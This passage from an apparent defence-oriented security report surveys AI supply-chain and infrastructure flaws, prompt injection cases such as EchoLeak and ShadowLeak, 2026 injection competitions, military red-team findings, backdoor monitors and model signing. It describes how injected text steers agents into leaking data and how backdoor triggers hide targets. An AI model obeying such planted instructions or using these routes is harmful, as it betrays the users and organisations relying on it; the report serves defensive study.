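Keeping Ray off the internet is not always enough. In versions before 2.52.0, a malicious web page could send commands through a developer's browser to a Ray server on the developer's computer (CVE-2025-62593). On 17 August 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting this flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop using it, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports. That week CISA also added a flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments and storing models,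 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, according to TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*.

### Containers that share a graphics processor

Programs belonging to different users often share a server and its graphics processors, with containers to keep them apart. Before a container can use a graphics processor, a helper program called the NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up the connection from outside the container, with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the helper accepted settings from the container, so a malicious container could make it run the attacker's code and take over the whole machine (CVE-2025-23266). The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7 and scored 9.0 for severity.

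The attacker needs somebody to run his container, but he does not need a network route to the server. A compromised supplier could deliver the container, or a customer of a shared cloud service could upload one. If the drone's vendor trained the detector on a rented machine, another customer on that machine could have stolen or altered the detector. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* shows that CISA knew of no exploitation as of 18 July 2025, three days after NVIDIA published its warning.

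Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and advises against relying on containers alone. Virtual machines separate users more strongly because each machine has its own operating system. Wiz also argues that old-fashioned infrastructure flaws are a more immediate threat to AI than attacks that use AI. The company sells cloud security, so it has an interest in this view, but the attacks on Ray support it.

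### Connectors and prompt injection

An agent uses connectors to search files, read email or operate other programs. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent sends requests through the connector, and the results become part of the model's input.

Connectors have ordinary software flaws too. In 2025 the security company JFrog found that a malicious server could run commands on a user's computer through mcp-remote, a program that links agents to remote MCP servers (CVE-2025-6514). The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and an update fixed it. But even a connector with no programming errors can pass an outsider's text to the model, which may follow instructions in it.

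This happens because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. A developer can mark a document as data, but the mark is just more input and doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the document as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a web form becomes a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, but current language models have no equivalent separation.

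The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. Suppose an enemy leaves a document for the air force to capture, and hides in it an instruction for any AI to ignore a certain bridge. An agent that can only write summaries might leave out the bridge. If it can also search files and send messages, a different instruction might make it leak a plan. If it can edit the targeting network, the enemy might be able to make it delete the bridge from it.

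David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can directly use any tool the model can call. He also recommends a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant that reads enemy documents could not edit anything, so a person would have to act on its summary.

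### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they can access. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that let an outsider steal some of this information by sending a single email. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click anything. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for the answer.

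Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past Copilot's safeguards. The controls in the table's last column draw on their advice and David C's.

| What happened | Why the safeguards failed | Stronger control |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email entered Copilot's input | A filter for hidden instructions missed it because it read like a normal request to a colleague | Keep outsiders' email separate from internal files |
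| Copilot gathered confidential information | Copilot had the employee's access rights while it followed the outsider's text | Reduce its rights whenever it reads outside text |
| Copilot put the information into a web address in its answer | A filter removed ordinary links but missed another way of writing them | Remove every external link and image |
| The employee's software fetched the address automatically | The list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on | Approve only services that cannot contact other sites |

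Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before it became public, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Customers did not need to install anything, and they could not have repaired the service themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

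The only known data thefts using EchoLeak were researchers' demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of attackers turning prompt injection into actual data theft from a production system. Copilot also had a similar flaw earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 that hid a user's data in a link. It worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

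On a closed military network, the information could not have reached the attacker, although his email could still have distorted Copilot's answer. Monitoring one's own network is less useful when the agent runs on a supplier's servers. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the stolen email data would have left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's security staff could not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

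### How well defences worked in 2026

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, filter out suspicious text, or limit from outside what the agent may do.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to make AI agents take harmful actions and hide this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648 of 272,000). Of the 13 leading models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. Even 0.5% is a high rate for an agent that reads strangers' email, because an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if attempts were independent.

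Attacks saved from this competition work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). But the participants wrote those attacks for other models. To test whether new attacks would work, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, had a group of AI agents write some. The agents shared notes and could see how close each attempt came to success.

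The test consisted of 100 simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to book a tutoring session, but a tool's reply contained an instruction to record someone's vital signs. The attacking agents reliably succeeded even against models that had seemed robust, and every target was less resistant when the attackers used a more capable model. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted poorly. This matters to armed forces because open-weight models are one of the few kinds they can run on a closed network without the developer's help.

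The conditions favoured the attackers. They received a score after each attempt, which an outsider emailing a closed network would not. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Gemini's protections outside the model and chose harmless actions as the attackers' goals, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would have helped less than usual. They wanted to measure whether a model follows the right person's instructions, not how often a real attack would cause damage.

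Limits enforced outside the model may work better. Progent, for example, is a program that restricts which tools an agent can call and how it can use them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test by Progent's developers in which attacks designed to defeat Progent succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, while the agent could still do its work. The developers were testing their own product, and they used an older model, GPT-4o, and different tasks, so these rates can't be compared with the competition's.

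The attacks on Progent targeted a language model it uses to update its rules. Fixed rules would remove that target but make the agent less flexible. If an agent has no permission to send messages, an attacker cannot make it send one.

### A conventional vulnerability or a new kind?

David C argues that prompt injection is a new kind of problem. In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

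Reddy and Gujral treat it more like a conventional vulnerability. They compare its severity to that of ordinary cyberattacks and match each step of EchoLeak to standard controls such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. In guidance on agents published in April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also advised organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. One of those agencies is the NCSC, David C's employer.

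The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the cause of the problem and the other how to manage it. The 2026 results support David C's view of the cause, since models' resistance fell as attackers became more capable. But conventional controls can still limit the damage. In EchoLeak, stricter rules for links and approved sites would have stopped the theft even though Copilot had followed the instructions in the email.

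An air force buying an AI system can check whether the supplier has installed Triton 25.07, but it can't rely on a version number to be sure that the model will ignore hidden instructions.

### The April 2026 guidance on agents

The guidance recommends letting agents use only approved tools, in versions that staff regularly check. Software should inspect the tools' replies for malicious instructions before the model acts on them. Tool descriptions need checking as well, because agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which an attacker can write. This precaution also helps against malicious skills.

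Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, and the system should check its permissions at every action. In a fictional example from the guidance, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only once, when it starts, and gives it broad access. An attacker later compromises the agent's scheduling tool, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to reach customers' accounts.

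The guidance calls for a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise make it skip that step. Agents should also have no permission to edit their own logs.

The strictest recommendation in the April guidance is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out many military uses, although the guidance notes that agents already support mission-critical work in defence. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cybersecurity. An air force could follow both recommendations by letting an agent sort routine security alerts but giving it no access to the targeting network. The April guidance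 does not measure how much protection its recommendations provide, and it says that methods for testing agents are still immature.

### Sensors, data links and maintenance ports

The drone's detector depends on a camera, a radio and a navigation receiver. The National Academies chapter warns that installing an AI component in a larger system exposes the component through sensor inputs, data streams and connections to other systems. It recommends that the system authenticate all of these, including the sensors. Authentication can show that a picture came from the drone's own camera and was not altered in transit, but it does not help against decoys.

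Civilian satellite-navigation signals have traditionally carried no proof of origin. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone and made it descend. Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate. If an enemy gave the surveillance drone a false position, the detector could label a launcher correctly while the targeting network received the wrong coordinates.

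Many small drones exchange commands and position reports with ground stations through the MAVLink protocol. Version 1.0 has no way to check who sent a command, a flaw the firm Alias Robotics reported as CVE-2020-10282. Version 2 can sign messages, but operators have to turn signing on. Someone within radio range of an unprotected drone could redirect it without compromising its AI.

In 2009 it emerged that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record video from the unencrypted data links of US Predator drones. If a modern drone's video included the boxes its detector draws around objects, an enemy who intercepted it could learn which disguises fooled the detector, without having to steal the model. Encrypting the link would prevent this.

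An attacker can also use one interface to reach another. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek entered a Jeep's entertainment system over its mobile connection and from there took control of its brakes and steering (CVE-2015-5611). No malicious use of the flaw came to light, but Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to install a fix. On a drone, a similar path might run from the radio to the computer that holds the model.

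Maintenance ports are especially sensitive because technicians use them to replace software. In 2023 German researchers reported 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which let an attacker run code on the drone or change its serial number. DJI fixed them. On the surveillance drone, anyone with a laptop and a few minutes at the port could replace the detector unless the drone accepts only software the air force has signed. According to the National Academies chapter, even a legitimate update to a sensor's software can change the data enough to make a model less accurate, so the air force should test the detector again after updating the camera's software.

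None of these cases involved an attack on a military AI component. Public catalogues list few flaws in weapons, partly because armed forces keep such flaws secret, so the catalogues are weak evidence of how exposed the interfaces of military AI are.

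## What have tests of military systems found, and what can tests not show?

The US armed forces employ specialists to test their weapons and networks by attacking them. Most of the results are secret, but auditors and test offices publish summaries. These summaries are the best public evidence of how easily an intruder could reach the AI in a military system, but they contain very little about what the intruder could then do to the AI.

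### How the tests work

Engineers carry out *developmental testing* while building a system, to find faults and check it against its specifications. For the surveillance drone, they would run the detector on footage it was not trained on and count the launchers it missed. In *operational testing*, ordinary crews use a nearly finished system on realistic missions, and independent testers judge how well it works. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this stage and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

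A cyber red team agrees on limits with the system's owner, looks for a way in, tries to take over more of the system and records whether the defenders notice. The team may start with the access of an outsider, a visitor who can touch the equipment but has no account, or an ordinary user. In *purple teaming*, attackers and defenders work together and fix flaws as they find them.

Some teams start by testing the physical security of military sites. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports nine such missions in that fiscal year, and the teams found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder go on to attack the networks.

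### Weapons tested between 2012 and 2017

The most detailed public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO reviewed cyber test reports on weapons still under development. In nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017, testers had found vulnerabilities that could stop the weapon from doing its job.

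The testers' methods were mostly simple. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so testers looked it up on the internet. One system limited each user's rights but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. A test official warned GAO against measuring security by such times, because an enemy prepared to spend months or years would hardly care whether a password took hours or days to break.

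The access these teams gained would have been enough to compromise an AI component. One team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system. With the same access to a drone's ground station, an intruder could change the detector's labels without altering the model. Another team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, as much as a thousand copies of a detector with 25 million parameters would take up.

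Defenders often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no attempt to hide. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. In another test the intrusion alarm worked, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. AI could make this problem worse, since people who use an AI detector every day expect it to be wrong sometimes and may not see its errors as signs of an attack.

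Programmes did not always fix the flaws that tests found. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in its previous assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials blamed a contractor's error.

Some programme officials considered the tests unrealistic because the testers had received design information that an enemy would lack. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy has far more time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate a capable one. This is a good defence of the tests as a way to find flaws, but the one-hour break-in is harder to interpret because GAO does not say how much that team knew beforehand.

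The tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. The tests that GAO reviewed also left out counterfeit parts. Such tests could easily miss intrusions through a supplier, such as the attacks on LiteLLM.

GAO kept its report unclassified by leaving out the names of the weapons and many details, so outsiders cannot check whether programmes repaired the flaws before fielding. The tests also took place before DoD had fielded much modern AI (Project Maven began in 2017), so they are evidence about the kind of computers and networks that now host military models, not about the models themselves.

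### More recent results

Red teams later found DoD's networks harder to breach. But for fiscal 2018, DOT&E estimated that the defences were not improving faster than potential adversaries' abilities (quoted in Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*).

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the attacks they were likely to face, including physical ones. Six could, two could in part and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The improvement may be chance, since at a true pass rate of 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time. It may also reflect the fact that DOT&E evaluates different systems each year.

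Some of the limits that GAO described remain. DOT&E rated the testing as fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and the shortcomings it listed included networks that cyber testers were not allowed to test. DOT&E has partly addressed testers' lack of time with six long-running campaigns, in which red teams keep their access to military networks and use it in several exercises.

Forces sometimes field equipment before testing is finished. The Navy has fielded five configurations of the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, without operationally testing how well they work. DOT&E has assessed the Triton's resistance to cyber attack, but the assessment is classified. DOT&E had too little data to judge the cyber survivability of the mine-hunting version of the Littoral Combat Ship, which controls an unmanned boat, and the Navy's programme office does not intend to carry out the missing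 evaluation.

Much less information is available about AI. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program listed 72 activities for fiscal 2025, and only one names AI and machine learning as its subject. The list gives no results. DOT&E also completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but its summary of the year's work gives only the report's title. DOT&E says that cyber test teams need more expertise in AI, cloud systems and radio links that carry mission data.

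In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), a GAO report of June 2026 found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". DOT&E had 173 systems to oversee in September 2025. That year it was too short of staff to send anyone to observe a cyber assessment of DoD's office software.

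The cuts came as DoD was trying to buy weapons faster. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the "middle tier" of acquisition, which skips some traditional steps. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. According to a summary by Simis, DOT&E staff told GAO that the armed services could use the pathway to avoid operational testing, though this concern is not evidence that any service has done so. New AI products are natural candidates for a fast pathway, so a gap in its oversight could affect them more than older kinds of weapon.

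### The Army's new command network

The best public example of security problems in an AI-enabled military system comes from a leaked memo. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a $100 million contract for a prototype. Anduril's partners include Palantir and Microsoft. In the memo, dated 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

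According to the memo, which Stone (2025) describes in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of users' actions. The system also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, also quotes the memo's criticism of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

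Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on existing features of its Lattice software that the first prototype had not included, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true even if the memo was right, because the flaw counts were for individual applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in early October that the developers had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

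These replies mostly concern what happened after the assessment, and Luckey's explanation supports the memo's description of the first prototype. Suppliers can add access controls quickly if their software already includes them. Reviewing hundreds of possible code flaws usually takes longer, and no public retest confirms how many remain. The evidence for the repairs therefore comes from the companies and officials responsible for the system.

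The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had evidence that the system worked. The Army kept testing the system with two divisions and declared it ready for wider use.

By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials say every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command has also assessed NGC2's defences alongside the other tests. During one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. Automatic isolation happens even if operators ignore a red warning light. But Axios doesn't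 report what the investigators found or how many attacks the monitoring missed, so it is hard to tell how well the software works.

The flaws the memo described were all ordinary security flaws. A user who can open every application can misuse an AI tool as easily as a mapping tool, and without logs nobody can trace who did it. This fits the National Academies committee's argument that weaknesses in the surrounding software often matter more than attacks on the model. The support is weak, because the published parts of the memo don't show whether anyone tried to attack the models.

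### Testing for attacks that nobody has foreseen

The committee accepted that Air Force testers cannot check every way of breaking into a system that contains a model, or every trigger that might activate a backdoor, so it gave them a narrower job. Developmental tests on withheld data can reveal an attack that makes a model generally less accurate. Red teams can look for new attacks, and testers can then add any detectable ones to their routine tests. The test data also needs protection, because an adversary who altered it could keep testers from examining an important situation.

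For attacks that appear only in service, the National Academies chapter proposes a *monitor*, a separate program that checks the AI's performance while it runs and acts if something goes wrong. To test the monitor, the testers make the AI fail on purpose. They might install a detector on the drone that is trained to miss most vehicles once it has seen a certain symbol, then fly the drone over vehicles at known positions and display the symbol. If the monitor raises no alarm, it needs more work. The testers can use any trigger, without having to guess an enemy's, because they are testing the response to a failure.

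The committee suggested this for attacks meant to reduce overall performance. A backdoor that hides only a few objects is much harder to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector normally misses 10% of launchers and that a monitor is allowed a 5% false alarm rate. If an attack raised the miss rate to 50%, the monitor would have a better than 80% chance of noticing the change after checking eight launchers. If the backdoor hid only the 2% of launchers with a blue square on the roof, the miss rate would rise to 11.8%, and the monitor would need to check about 1,800 launchers to have the same chance.

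Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are for a monitor that has the launchers' locations, as it would on a test range but not over enemy territory. A monitor in combat has to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden fall in detections or a disagreement with another sensor. A test with a simulated backdoor can show how well those signs reveal one kind of failure, but an enemy may cause a different one.

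Tests of the model alone also leave out its users. The committee found that the effects of adversarial attacks on people and AI working together are poorly understood (Finding 5-3). An experienced operator might notice that the drone has missed a launcher, or might trust the empty display and look elsewhere. Operational tests with real crews could measure this, but methods for testing AI are still developing. The Pentagon's developmental-test office, DTE&A, acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

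### SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme in 2025 to find out how attacks on AI work under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* explains that researchers usually test data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft in simulations or tightly controlled environments. Nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remained largely unknown. The committee had made a similar complaint about benchmark studies two years earlier.

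SABER is meant to build a red team that combines physical objects such as patches, adversarial attacks, computer intrusion and interference with radio signals. The team is to test autonomous ground vehicles and helicopter-type drones that the armed forces could field soon. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that the team would have to consider several sensors. This makes the task harder than in most of the camouflage experiments, because a printed pattern that fools a colour camera may not hide a vehicle's heat or shape.

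DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems. This could show how much a stolen model helps an attacker in the field. So far the evidence on that point comes from small experiments.

DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day presentation* (2025) states the hypothesis that a red team with these tools can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than one without them. If the results support it, forces will have a reason to add such tools to their operational tests. But the results would not necessarily show whether intrusion is the main route to the AI, because the comparison treats the four kinds of attack as one package. To help answer that question, DARPA would have to report how often each kind succeeded, what it cost and how much prior access the red team had.

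AFCEA, a defence communications association, reported that DARPA's SABER programme was due to last about two years. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems to develop attack techniques and tools. No test results had become public by late 2026, and DARPA may classify the most useful ones. SABER also concentrates on vehicles and drones, so it is unlikely to show how well a language-model assistant in a headquarters would resist hidden instructions.

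## How can a buyer check an AI component before installing it?

Suppose an air force orders a new detector for its surveillance drones. The vendor delivers a model file, a list of the labels the model can give, the inference software with its libraries, and documents describing them. Before installing anything, the buyer needs more than one check to find out whether these are the files the vendor released, how the vendor made them, what they contain and how they behave.

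### The eight-country guidance

In March 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US published joint guidance on AI supply chains. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, as published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. For the detector, its main advice is to verify the files, prefer formats that cannot run code, demand lists of components, quarantine outside data and test the model before use.

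Australia had published the original version alone in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes and highlights three additions: quarantining and testing data, testing models' performance, and revising an organisation's risk management when it adopts AI. Unlike the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the March version also tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) as well as a software bill of materials (SBOM), and to keep a registry of the model versions they have approved. The original described scanners for malware hidden in model weights as effective against some methods, but the new version drops this and advises users to assess such tools themselves.

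The guidance doesn't measure how well any of its measures work, and it leaves each organisation to decide which ones to put first.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one of the detector's parameters produces a completely different hash, and with a modern algorithm it is not practical to construct a second file with the same hash. If the delivered file's hash matches the one the vendor published, the file has not changed since the vendor calculated the hash. But an intruder who controls the vendor's website can replace both the file and the hash, so the buyer should get the hash by a separate route.

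The vendor creates a *digital signature* by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key made the signature. An intruder who replaces the file also needs the private key to sign the replacement.

Checking only the model's parameters is not enough, because an intruder could leave them unchanged and swap "launcher" and "lorry" in the list of labels. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a method that prevents this. A signing tool calculates a hash for every file that belongs to the model and writes the hashes into a manifest, which the vendor signs.

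The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the software works with models of any format or size. A vendor can sign a model with an ordinary pair of keys, a self-issued certificate, or a service called Sigstore. A self-issued certificate proves little until the buyer has confirmed whose it is, for example by getting it from the vendor in person.

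Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the Sigstore service as the default for signing models. The vendor's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived signing key to steal. Each signature is recorded in a log, so if somebody monitors the log, the vendor can notice a release it did not make.

There seems to be no published count of how many AI models are signed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The closest measurements are of commits, the individual changes that developers make to code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of about 400,000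 commits that users had pushed themselves. Signing a commit is a different task from signing a finished model, so these figures only weakly suggest that many models are unsigned.

The model that runs on the drone may differ from the one the vendor signed. A contractor may *quantise* the detector to fit the drone's processor, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. The converted file has a different hash, so the vendor's signature no longer matches it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap for language models. The buyer could ask the contractor to sign the converted file. If the conversion gives the same result every time, the buyer could instead repeat it from the signed original and compare hashes. The buyer should also test the converted detector, because rounding the parameters can change its output.

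### Build provenance, pinned versions and mirrors

A signature on the inference software identifies who released it, but the buyer also needs to know how they made it. *Build provenance* is a record of the source code and the build system that produced a package. Another OpenSSF project, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades these records.

| SLSA build level | What the vendor provides | What it adds |
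|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how it built the package | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service creates and signs | Exposes packages that somebody altered after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from them | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

At SLSA level 2 or 3, the buyer can reject a package that did not come from the vendor's build pipeline. But the build record does not show that the source code was safe, and it may not list everything the build downloaded.

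A *reproducible build* provides stronger evidence. The vendor supplies the source code and build instructions, and the buyer builds the package independently and compares its hash with that of the delivered package. If the process is fully repeatable, a mismatch means that the delivered package contains something other than what the supplied code and instructions produce. This check is much harder to apply to the detector itself. Training is expensive to repeat, and small differences in the order of calculations can produce slightly different parameters, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering.

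After approving a version, the buyer can pin its hash and keep a copy on a *private mirror*, an internal server from which all the buyer's computers install software. A mirror would have protected users from the fake PyTorch component of 2022 if their computers had installed packages only from it. A mirror provides little protection if it automatically copies every new public release. Like a cooldown, pinning delays urgent fixes, so the buyer needs a quick way to approve them.

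### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) gives each component's name, version, producer, hash, licence and dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), co-authored with other US and foreign agencies, replaced a 2021 list that covered only top-level dependencies. The new list also covers indirect dependencies, which matters for packages such as LiteLLM that many users receive through another package. Whoever writes an SBOM should also state whether missing information is unknown or withheld.

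An ordinary SBOM would list the drone's video library but not where the training footage came from. In May 2026, CISA and agencies from the other G7 countries published minimum elements for an AIBOM, which they call an "SBOM for AI". The fields are sorted into seven groups (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

| Group | Examples of fields | What the buyer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, date and signature of the AIBOM | Who compiled the list, and when |
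| System | Components, data flows, intended use | Whether the software sends video to an outside service |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, earlier models | Whether the vendor started from a stranger's YOLO model |
| Datasets | Origin, hash, labelling, sensitivity | Where the footage came from and how people labelled it |
| Infrastructure | Firmware, libraries, link to a hardware list | Which graphics software the detector needs |
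| Security | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Whether the vendor trained the detector to resist attacks |
| Performance | Security test scores, uptime, delay | How quickly the system answers |

The elements are voluntary. The working group considered but left out a field for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help a buyer judge the damage a compromise could do.

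Public models often lack the information to fill these fields. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads and score each out of 100 for completeness. The average was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7, including the 20 points that every AIBOM received for basic structure. Only 39% named a dataset and 17% listed technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but it was a placeholder in all except 211 (0.22%).

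A vendor writing an AIBOM for a paying customer could do better than the program, which worked from public web pages and may have missed some of the information there. An air force can also ask for missing fields, but it then has to decide whether to believe the answers. As CISA points out, a signature on an SBOM confirms who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is accurate or complete. A buyer can analyse the delivered software for components the vendor left out, but has no equally reliable way to work out which datasets trained a finished detector.

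One solution is to record which datasets are used during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates and signs such a record, including hashes and details of the computing environment. The buyer could use the record to check that the vendor trained on the footage it claimed to use. The check would not reveal poisoned footage, which has a valid hash like any other file.

### Safe formats and scanners

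If the vendor delivers the detector as a safetensors file, the buyer avoids the commands that a pickle file can run when it loads. According to the eight-country guidance, safer formats rarely have significant downsides. If the vendor offers only pickle, the buyer can use a restricted loader, but it may reject a harmless detector. Qin and colleagues note that one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 36 of 51 harmless YOLO models in its developers' own tests. If the loader rejects the detector, the buyer may have to rely on scanners.

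Most scanners search a file for suspicious functions without running it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared four such scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs the model and records its calls to the operating system. The comparison used a standard set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They then used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. Ali and Case classed two of the 41 as real-world malware.

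| Scanner | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Malicious uploads caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
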